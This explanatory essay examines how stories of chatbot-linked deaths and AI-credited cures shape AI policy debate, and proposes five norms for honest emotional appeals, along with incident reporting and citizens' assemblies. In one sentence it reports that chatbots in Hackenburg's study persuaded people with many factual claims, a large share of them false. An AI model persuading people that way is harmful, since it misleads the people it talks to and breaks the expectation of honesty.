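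They were less sure that the certainty of a death is a reason to give it more weight. Many people would rather take a 50% chance of losing $100 than lose $50 for certain, but it is unclear whether this attitude should govern decisions about lives. The arguments about Jones offer a better reason. Someone who will certainly die without help has more at stake than someone whose risk would fall by three percentage points. This favors the first person in a one-to-one comparison, but it does not by itself settle a choice between one certain death and three probable ones.

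The share of the reference group at risk matters when it reflects the danger each person faces, but it should not matter when it depends only on how somebody describes the group. Jenni and Loewenstein saw no reason to treat a disease that kills everyone in the susceptible 10% of a population differently from one that kills 10% of a population in which everyone is susceptible. Daniels and Frick would have a reason to treat them differently if a cheap test could identify the susceptible people, because those people would then face certain death. Jenni and Loewenstein did accept that wiping out a whole family might be worse than killing the same number of people across a country.

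The share of the group had the most support as a cause in the experiments. But people who preferred ending all 25 deaths at one interchange were not necessarily responding to concentrated danger, since each driver who uses the interchange may face only a small risk.

Jenni and Loewenstein called the moral status of timing ambiguous, and noted that responsibility and blame become much more prominent after an accident. When the rock falls, Jones begins to need rescue and the company may begin to owe it to him, though his life is no more valuable than before. A family has a claim for the loss of a child only after the child has died, while a legislature writing next year's rules must consider children who are all still alive.

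## Which norms of argument would help people decide well

Legislators will keep hearing stories from parents who have lost a child and patients who credit AI with their recovery. Writers on emotion in politics disagree about how much such stories should count, but most could accept a few simple rules, such as requiring speakers to say how common a case is and how they chose it. The rules would have a limited effect, because people forget figures faster than stories and AI companies hold many of the figures.

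### Empathy and fear as guides to policy

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues that empathy should not guide policy. He defines empathy as putting yourself in another person's shoes and feeling their pain, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *The dark side of empathy*. He recommends compassion instead, a more distant kind of concern. In Guernica's interview *The Trouble with Empathy*, he called empathy "innumerate" because it fixes attention on one individual. As a result, he argued, people care more about a girl stuck in a well than about climate change, and a story about one person's suffering can lead a country into a war that kills millions. In a passage quoted by the Center for Building a Culture of Empathy, Bloom accepts empathy in private life and says parents should feel it for their children, but warns that as a guide to policy it often leads in "irrational and cruel directions".

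The girl in the well is a weaker example than it used to be, because large replications found that identifying a victim hardly changes how much people give. Bloom's argument about attention is stronger. Editors and campaigners choose whose suffering the public hears about, so even someone who responds consistently can respond only to the stories that reach them.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes probability neglect, in which people with strong feelings about an outcome give little thought to how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee in which the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the typical participant would pay $1 and $18. Someone frightened by a death linked to a chatbot, or by the idea of extinction, may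 react much the same way whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in ten million.

Sunstein wants governments to respond to the public's values but not to its factual mistakes, and to use cost-benefit analysis to tell them apart. That is sound advice for driverless cars, where crash rates exist, but for chatbots and superintelligence an official would have to make up the most important numbers.

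### Emotion as a way of noticing what matters

Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks that officials who set aside the public's emotions lose information. A standard risk assessment multiplies the probability of a harm by its size. In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018), Roeser argues that sympathy and indignation help people notice what this calculation leaves out, such as whether those at risk agreed to it and whether somebody else profits. She accepts that emotions can mislead, and proposes asking people in public debates about risk what they feel and why, so that others can examine their reasons.

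Jane Doe told senators about a contract that capped a chatbot company's liability at $100. Anger at that contract draws attention to an unfair term, which would be unfair even if it affected only a few families.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum treats emotions as judgements about what is important to us. In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), she divides compassion into three beliefs: that the suffering is serious, that the person does not deserve it, and that the person's welfare matters to me. A listener can question each one. For example, OpenAI argued in court that Adam Raine had broken its terms of use, which bears on the second belief because it would make him partly responsible for his death.

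None of the three beliefs is about how often such suffering occurs or what would prevent it. Compassion for the Raine family can therefore be fully justified without settling whether a particular bill is good.

The political theorist Sharon Krause argues that feeling belongs in public debate because people cannot weigh considerations they do not care about. In *Civil Passions* (2008), she argues that being impartial means considering the feelings of everyone a decision affects, including people who are unpopular or far away. By that standard, the problem with the Senate's chatbot hearing in September 2025 was its choice of witnesses, who included three parents but nobody whom a chatbot had helped.

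Krause and Bloom both want concern to extend beyond the people whose stories are told, but Krause would take more people's feelings into account, while Bloom would have us care without sharing anyone's pain. Krause's approach suits groups that can send someone to testify. It does little for people who escaped injury because a Waymo car was driving instead of a human, since nobody can identify them. Sunstein's calculations account for them better.

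### When an appeal to pity is a fallacy

The philosopher Douglas Walton thought it too simple to list the appeal to pity as a fallacy, as logic textbooks traditionally do. *The Place of Emotion in Argument* (Walton, 1992) works through 56 cases and sorts appeals into those that are reasonable though not conclusive, those that are weak and need further questions, and those that are fallacious. Because calling an appeal fallacious is a serious accusation, Walton held that whoever does so must support it with evidence from the text and its context.

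Whether an emotional appeal is relevant depends largely on the question under discussion. A tenant's illness is relevant to whether a landlord should allow more time for the rent, but not to whether the boiler is safe. Similarly, a parent's grief over a child's death is relevant to whether the law should let families sue, but not to whether such deaths are becoming more common.

Walton returned to the subject in *Appeal to Pity*, which uses real cases to show how such arguments work and how people exploit them. In a notorious example from October 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, a 15-year-old girl introduced as Nayirah wept as she told members of Congress that Iraqi soldiers had taken babies out of incubators in a Kuwaiti hospital and left them to die. Investigators later found no basis for the story. The girl was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to Washington, and her testimony was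 part of a public relations campaign, financed mainly by Kuwaitis, to win American support for a war.

If Nayirah's story had been true, pity for the babies would have been relevant, since an atrocity is one reason to use force against those committing it. But the story still would not have shown that a war would save more lives than it took. The appeal was so harmful because it was false and the audience did not know who the girl was or who had arranged her appearance.

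### Persuasion that works equally well for false claims

*“Debate” Versus Persuasion* (Current Affairs, 2017) makes a practical case for emotional appeals. It argues that persuaders need logic, emotion and the audience's trust, and that people on the left who disdain the last two will lose to opponents who think hard about persuasion. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that emotional rhetoric is a "symmetric weapon", one that works as well for bad causes as for good ones. According to *Asymmetric Weapons*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, he noted that Martin Luther King and Hitler both made persuasive emotional appeals. He argued that a side relying on such methods can win only by coincidence, so he preferred methods, such as reasoned debate, that work better for people who are right. The summary also cites Davis Kingsley's warning that some methods favour people who are wrong.

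Requiring stories to be true would rule out fabrications like Nayirah's testimony, but campaigners on either side could still find a true and moving story for almost any claim. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, so if only one in ten million had a particular experience, campaigners would have 80 people to choose from. An accurate count of the people a chatbot helps and harms, by contrast, could not support both sides' claims about which group is larger.

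Figures give an honest speaker an advantage only if somebody is likely to check them. The chatbots in Hackenburg's study persuaded people by making many factual claims, a large share of them false.

### The advice to use vivid harms

Trippenbach and colleagues found in a survey that messages about jobs and children ranked far above messages about extinction. Their advice to campaigners raises all these issues. They note that people who hear about Adam Raine's death may think such deaths are more common than they are, because of the availability heuristic. They then recommend vivid stories of present harm, "regardless of how common they may be", to make AI a more important political issue.

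Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public cares little about an issue, lobbyists and officials decide it, and that technology companies have the stronger lobby. Public attention to AI is low. In surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues think outrage over children's deaths could produce laws on safety testing, independent audits and liability, which would also help prevent a catastrophe. They compare this with environmental policy, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single agenda.

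The objection is that the advice exploits an error Trippenbach and colleagues have just described. They could reply that a campaigner can draw attention to a death and ask for a hearing without making anyone believe anything false. One death can be a good reason to hold a hearing however rare such deaths are, just as one crash is a reason to inspect an aircraft. But in their own account, the story gets attention partly by making the harm seem common.

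One way to tell the two uses apart is to ask whether the appeal would still persuade people if the campaigner explained the method to them. A campaigner who says "This boy died, nobody knows how many others have, and we want a law that makes companies find out" is just as persuasive after explaining why he told the story. A campaigner who chose the boy because the audience will overestimate how many others there are would be less persuasive if he admitted it.

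The argument about lobbyists also looks weaker after Colorado. Juliana Peralta's death brought the state's chatbot bill plenty of attention, but her mother thought the resulting bill so favourable to the companies that she asked the governor to veto it. This suggests that attention, though it may be necessary for a good law, is not enough. Trippenbach and colleagues had warned that campaigns about immediate harms may stall at shallow measures, such as age limits, or give opponents an excuse to dismiss AI risk as a moral panic.

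Companies can tell unrepresentative stories too, by publicising a rare cure without saying that it is rare. The successful campaigns that Trippenbach and colleagues cite include gun rights as well as civil rights and climate action, so their examples illustrate Alexander's point. If both sides tell unrepresentative stories, the side with more money can tell more of them. In the 2026 midterms, the better-funded side seems to have been Leading the Future, the network opposed to rules that constrain AI. A bereaved parent can reach a Senate committee without that money, which partly makes up for the imbalance, but the parent can do so while being honest about how common such cases are.

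Someone who signs a petition after reading about a child's suicide may not realise that the organiser's main aim is to prevent human extinction. If the proposed law would also protect children, the signer gets what they wanted. If it applied only to incidents with more than 50 casualties, it would not have covered Adam Raine, and using his story to promote it would be misleading.

Campaigners can therefore accept part of this advice. They can legitimately use vivid cases to get attention, "regardless of how common they may be," but they should never leave the audience with a false idea of how common those cases are.

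### Five norms and ten appeals

Five norms would let campaigners keep telling their stories while correcting the mistakes that listeners are likely to make. The table applies each norm to one appeal from people who want AI restricted and one from people who want it developed faster.

| Norm | Appeal for restriction | Appeal for development |
|---|---|---|
| Say how common the case is | Adam Raine's death: there were about two dozen lawsuits against OpenAI by July 2026, and nobody knows the true rate | Joseph Coates's recovery: nobody has counted how often a treatment suggested by AI fails |
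| Say what would have happened otherwise | Jeffrey Nissen's death: a driver who was not relying on Tesla's driver-assistance software might or might not have seen his motorcycle | The girl in Santa Monica: Waymo's claim that a human would have hit her faster comes from its own model |
| Hold the other side's stories to the same standard | Anyone who takes Sewell Setzer's death as proof that chatbots kill should take Pierre Cote's account as proof that they save lives | If delaying a cure is "a form of murder", as Marc Andreessen wrote, so is releasing a dangerous product too early |
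| Disclose how the case was chosen and who paid | The Senate's chatbot hearing: the witnesses included parents with lawsuits and nobody whom a chatbot had helped | Carolina Millon at the launch of GPT-5: OpenAI selected her, and her husband worked there |
| Let the people concerned speak for themselves | Juliana Peralta's death: a Colorado senator cited it for an amendment to a bill that her mother opposed | Patients awaiting cures: Andreessen speaks for them without asking what risks they would accept |

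The first norm must allow "nobody knows" as an answer. If it required a figure, families would have to keep quiet until a company chose to publish one. A speaker who does give a figure should also say what it counts. OpenAI, for example, has estimated how many users show signs of suicidal planning. A campaigner who presented that estimate as the number of people ChatGPT had harmed would appear to follow the norm while breaking it.

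Waymo said what would have happened with a human driver in Santa Monica, but its answer depended on how fast it assumed the driver would be going. A speaker should therefore state the main assumption behind a counterfactual so that a critic can try a different one. A senator or company that uses a family's story to argue for a policy has this duty, but it would be cruel to ask the same of grieving parents, who can't know what their child would have done.

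People who hold both sides to the same standard can still reach different verdicts on different stories. Alex's diagnosis, which a surgeon confirmed, is better evidence of benefit than Cote's account, and a lawsuit with complete chat records is better evidence of harm than a rumour. Listeners can test themselves for bias by imagining that the story supported the opposite policy and considering what they would then have asked the speaker.

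A story can be true no matter who paid for it, and how the campaigner found it often matters more. An honest organiser could tell the audience that the story was the most striking of 3,000 that people had sent in. Better still, the organiser could pick three at random and tell them all. These would usually be duller but would give a more accurate idea of what ordinary users experience.

People who speak for themselves can correct those who use their names, as Cynthia Montoya did in Colorado. This norm has limits, because neither a child who has died nor someone not yet born can testify. A witness also has authority on only some questions. Montoya knows far more than the senator about what happened to Juliana, but she has no special knowledge of whether a weak law is better than none. The senator could have acknowledged their disagreement in a sentence and then argued for the amendment on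 its merits.

### Whether listeners would use the information

Evidence on how people respond to stories and statistics suggests that these norms would work better in some settings than in others. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) pooled 61 papers that compared the two. Anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, for example because a threat was severe, concerned their health or affected them personally. Statistics were more persuasive when engagement was low, as with a mild threat or one to other people. Booth (2020), in the university press release *UTA study*, describes the research as showing that people rely more on anecdotes when they feel anxious and vulnerable.

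On this evidence, a worried parent is most likely to overlook a base rate. A legislator considering other people's children might give it more weight, although suicide is a severe health threat no matter who hears about it. The participants in Hackenburg's experiment, who had no personal stake in many of the issues, also found information more persuasive than stories. Publication bias may have inflated these differences, as it seems to have done in the charity experiments.

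Even listeners who take in a figure may soon forget it. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann gave people information about imaginary products, either as statistics or as a story about one case. Over a day, the statistics' effect on people's beliefs faded by 73% and the stories' effect by 32%. A figure disclosed at a hearing may thus have little influence on a vote the following week.

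A story can also keep influencing people after a correction. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) asked 1,500 people to estimate what percentage of analysts had rated an imaginary company positively. Participants saw one analyst's recommendation, sometimes with a short story supporting it, and then learned that some of this information was about a different company and therefore worthless. The worthless recommendation still shifted their estimates by about one percentage point on its own and by 4.2 points with a story. Telling people beforehand that the information was irrelevant did not remove the difference.

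People were also more confident after a false story, even though their beliefs were further from the truth. About a third of the story's extra influence appeared among participants who said it had not influenced them. The three-point gap is small, and guesses about imaginary companies are very different from views on a chatbot law. The study also compared the story with a single recommendation, so it is not evidence about how people treat base rates. Still, the result is a reason to check a story before telling it, since a later apology may not fully undo its effect.

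The experiment also suggests a partial remedy, because the lasting effect disappeared when Musolff and colleagues replaced the stories with ones that neither praised nor criticised the company. Safety investigators already write this way, as the National Transportation Safety Board did in its account of the Santa Monica crash. A legislative committee could ask its staff for a neutral account of each case it hears about, including the base rate, and give members the document again just before they vote.

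Asking listeners to argue against what they hear may also help. Giberson's *When Stories Compete with Statistics for Attention, Stories Win* describes research on accounting decisions in which anecdotes swayed people even when better statistics were available. Encouraging people to think of counterarguments, or to take a more scientific outlook, reduced some of that influence. Telling donors about the identifiable victim effect did not make them more generous to statistical victims, so this approach is more promising. A committee chair could put the third norm into practice by asking each witness's supporters for the best opposing case.

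### Stories and respect between opponents

Personal stories may earn more respect from political opponents than facts do. Kubin, Puryear and colleagues (2021), in *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts*, ran 15 studies on whether Americans respect opponents more when they support their views with experience or with facts. When asked in advance, 56% of people said that facts would make them respect an opponent's opinion, and 21% said personal experience would. But people responded to actual arguments with more respect when those arguments drew on experience. In one study, members of the research team posed as passers-by and talked about guns with 153 people in North Carolina. Participants showed more respect when the team members described an experience than when they cited facts.

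The experience had to be relevant, and it was most effective when it involved harm. Opponents who had suffered themselves received an average respect rating of 5.08, compared with 4.66 when the victim was a friend or relative and 4.21 when the opponent had only read about the victim. This supports the norm of letting people speak for themselves, since a senator who repeats a family's story is closer to someone who has read about a victim than to someone who has suffered.

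Kubin and colleagues report a pooled effect on respect of 1.86 standard deviations, which is hard to reconcile with their individual studies. The averages from those studies imply differences of roughly 0.3 to 1 standard deviations, which is still large for this field. One of the larger studies also suggests that giving facts is better than giving no reasons. Participants rated a Black woman who disagreed with them about guns 5.40 when she gave an experience, 5.05 when she gave facts and 4.70 when she gave no reasons.

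But people can respect a speaker without agreeing, and neither respect nor agreement makes a story true. In a study about immigration, participants thought one ordinary person's experience was truer than a scientist's research on the policy's effects. Kubin and colleagues suggest that opponents can answer one statistic with another, whereas people seldom doubt someone's account of their own experience. A false witness would benefit from the same trust, as Nayirah did. Kubin and colleagues propose starting a conversation with experiences, to build respect, and bringing in facts when discussing the details of policy. A hearing on chatbots could follow that order if it gave the facts as much time as the experiences.

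### Is restraint surrender?

A campaigner might reply that being honest about numbers puts them at a disadvantage when the other side has more money and fewer scruples. Some evidence supports this. In the original Rokia experiments, donors who saw figures alongside her story gave less than those who saw the story alone. But that result concerned donations, and another finding from the same set of experiments failed to replicate. Nobody seems to have tested whether adding a base rate to a story about AI makes it less persuasive.

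Campaigners who follow these norms would probably give up only a small advantage. In Ward's experiment, stories about one victim raised concern only slightly more than statistics did. Campaigners could also keep telling stories, as long as they added a sentence or two. If they exaggerate, an opponent who discovers the true figure can use it to discredit the whole campaign. Alcohol, tobacco and car safety campaigners have had decades of statistics to rely on, whereas advocates of AI regulation are still building a reputation and have more to lose from being caught exaggerating.

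Honest campaigners may still sometimes lose. An advertisement in the last week of an election may sway voters before anyone can check it, and its sponsor may not care about being trusted afterwards. Relying on campaigners' restraint is unrealistic in such cases. Editors and committee chairs are better placed to apply the norms, because they can impose them on both sides at once. A newspaper could refuse to print a story about a death or a cure without saying how common such outcomes are, and a chair could invite people a product had helped as well as people it had harmed.

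### Who holds the figures?

The other objection is that a norm about base rates favours companies. OpenAI knows how many conversations its systems flag and how its models replied, while a grieving family knows about one child. If the family must supply a rate before anyone will listen, the company can win the argument by withholding its data.

This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on whoever has the data. A company that could measure how often its chatbot mishandles suicidal users, but chooses not to, cannot fairly dismiss a case as an anecdote. Similarly, American courts sometimes let jurors infer that evidence a party destroyed would have hurt its case. The public should apply this idea cautiously, since a company may have legitimate privacy reasons for withholding data or may not have the data. OpenAI, for example, probably does not know how many flagged users later died. But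 uncertainty that a company could reduce at modest cost should not count in its favour.

Laws that require companies to report incidents can be more reliable than suspicion, and they already work for driverless cars. Federal rules require robotaxi companies to report crashes, so Teoh and colleagues could check Waymo's record without relying only on the company's own count. A similar register for chatbots would have to define an incident, cover every large company and record the number of users or conversations, because incident rates can't be calculated without a total. The public AI Incident Database is useful for finding examples, but it draws largely on news reports and has the same gaps as the news.

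Reporting can also put honest companies at a disadvantage if the most careful one reports the most incidents and so looks the most dangerous. Aviation deals with this partly through a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers report their mistakes to NASA instead of the regulator that could penalise them, and those who promptly report an accidental violation usually escape a penalty. Because these reports are voluntary, they help explain how things go wrong but are a poor measure of how often. AI regulators would need mandatory reports as well as voluntary ones, and audits to catch companies that file false reports, as Cruise did.

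Researchers with access to chatbot conversations could estimate how often chatbots reply badly, which incident reports don't show. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers apply for data from the largest online platforms, and a legislature could extend this to chatbots. Independent clinicians might then read a random sample of conversations about suicide, with identifying details removed. OpenAI has not said how often ChatGPT replies badly in ordinary use. A sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about 70 bad replies if the rate is 7%, and three or four if it is 0.35%. Legislators could tell these rates apart even if clinicians disagreed about many individual replies.

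The privacy problem is serious because people tell chatbots things they would not tell their families, and they can sometimes be recognised even after their names are removed. Researchers could work on the company's own secure computers and take away only totals, but they would still be reading conversations that users thought were private. A legislature should therefore decide openly whether the knowledge is worth the loss of privacy.

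Better figures would not settle how to weigh a few grave harms against many small benefits. Some governments have put such questions to citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people chosen to reflect the population hear evidence over several weekends and then make recommendations. Ireland's assembly considered abortion in 2016 and 2017. Its 99 members heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners on both sides, and listened to women describe their own experiences. They recommended changing the constitutional ban, and about two-thirds of voters supported repeal in a 2018 referendum.

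An assembly on chatbots could hear Montoya and Cote on the same day, question the researchers who had read the sample of conversations, and take weeks to decide. Members who forgot a figure could ask for it again, which viewers of a 30-second advertisement cannot do. Krause would approve of the range of feelings in the room, and Sunstein would approve of the experts' involvement.

Whoever chose the witnesses could still bias the result, so the assembly would need the same rules about selection and payment as a campaign. Its members could also do little with a rate that nobody had measured, so a government that wanted their judgement on chatbots would have to collect the data first. A legislature could still ignore recommendations it did not like.
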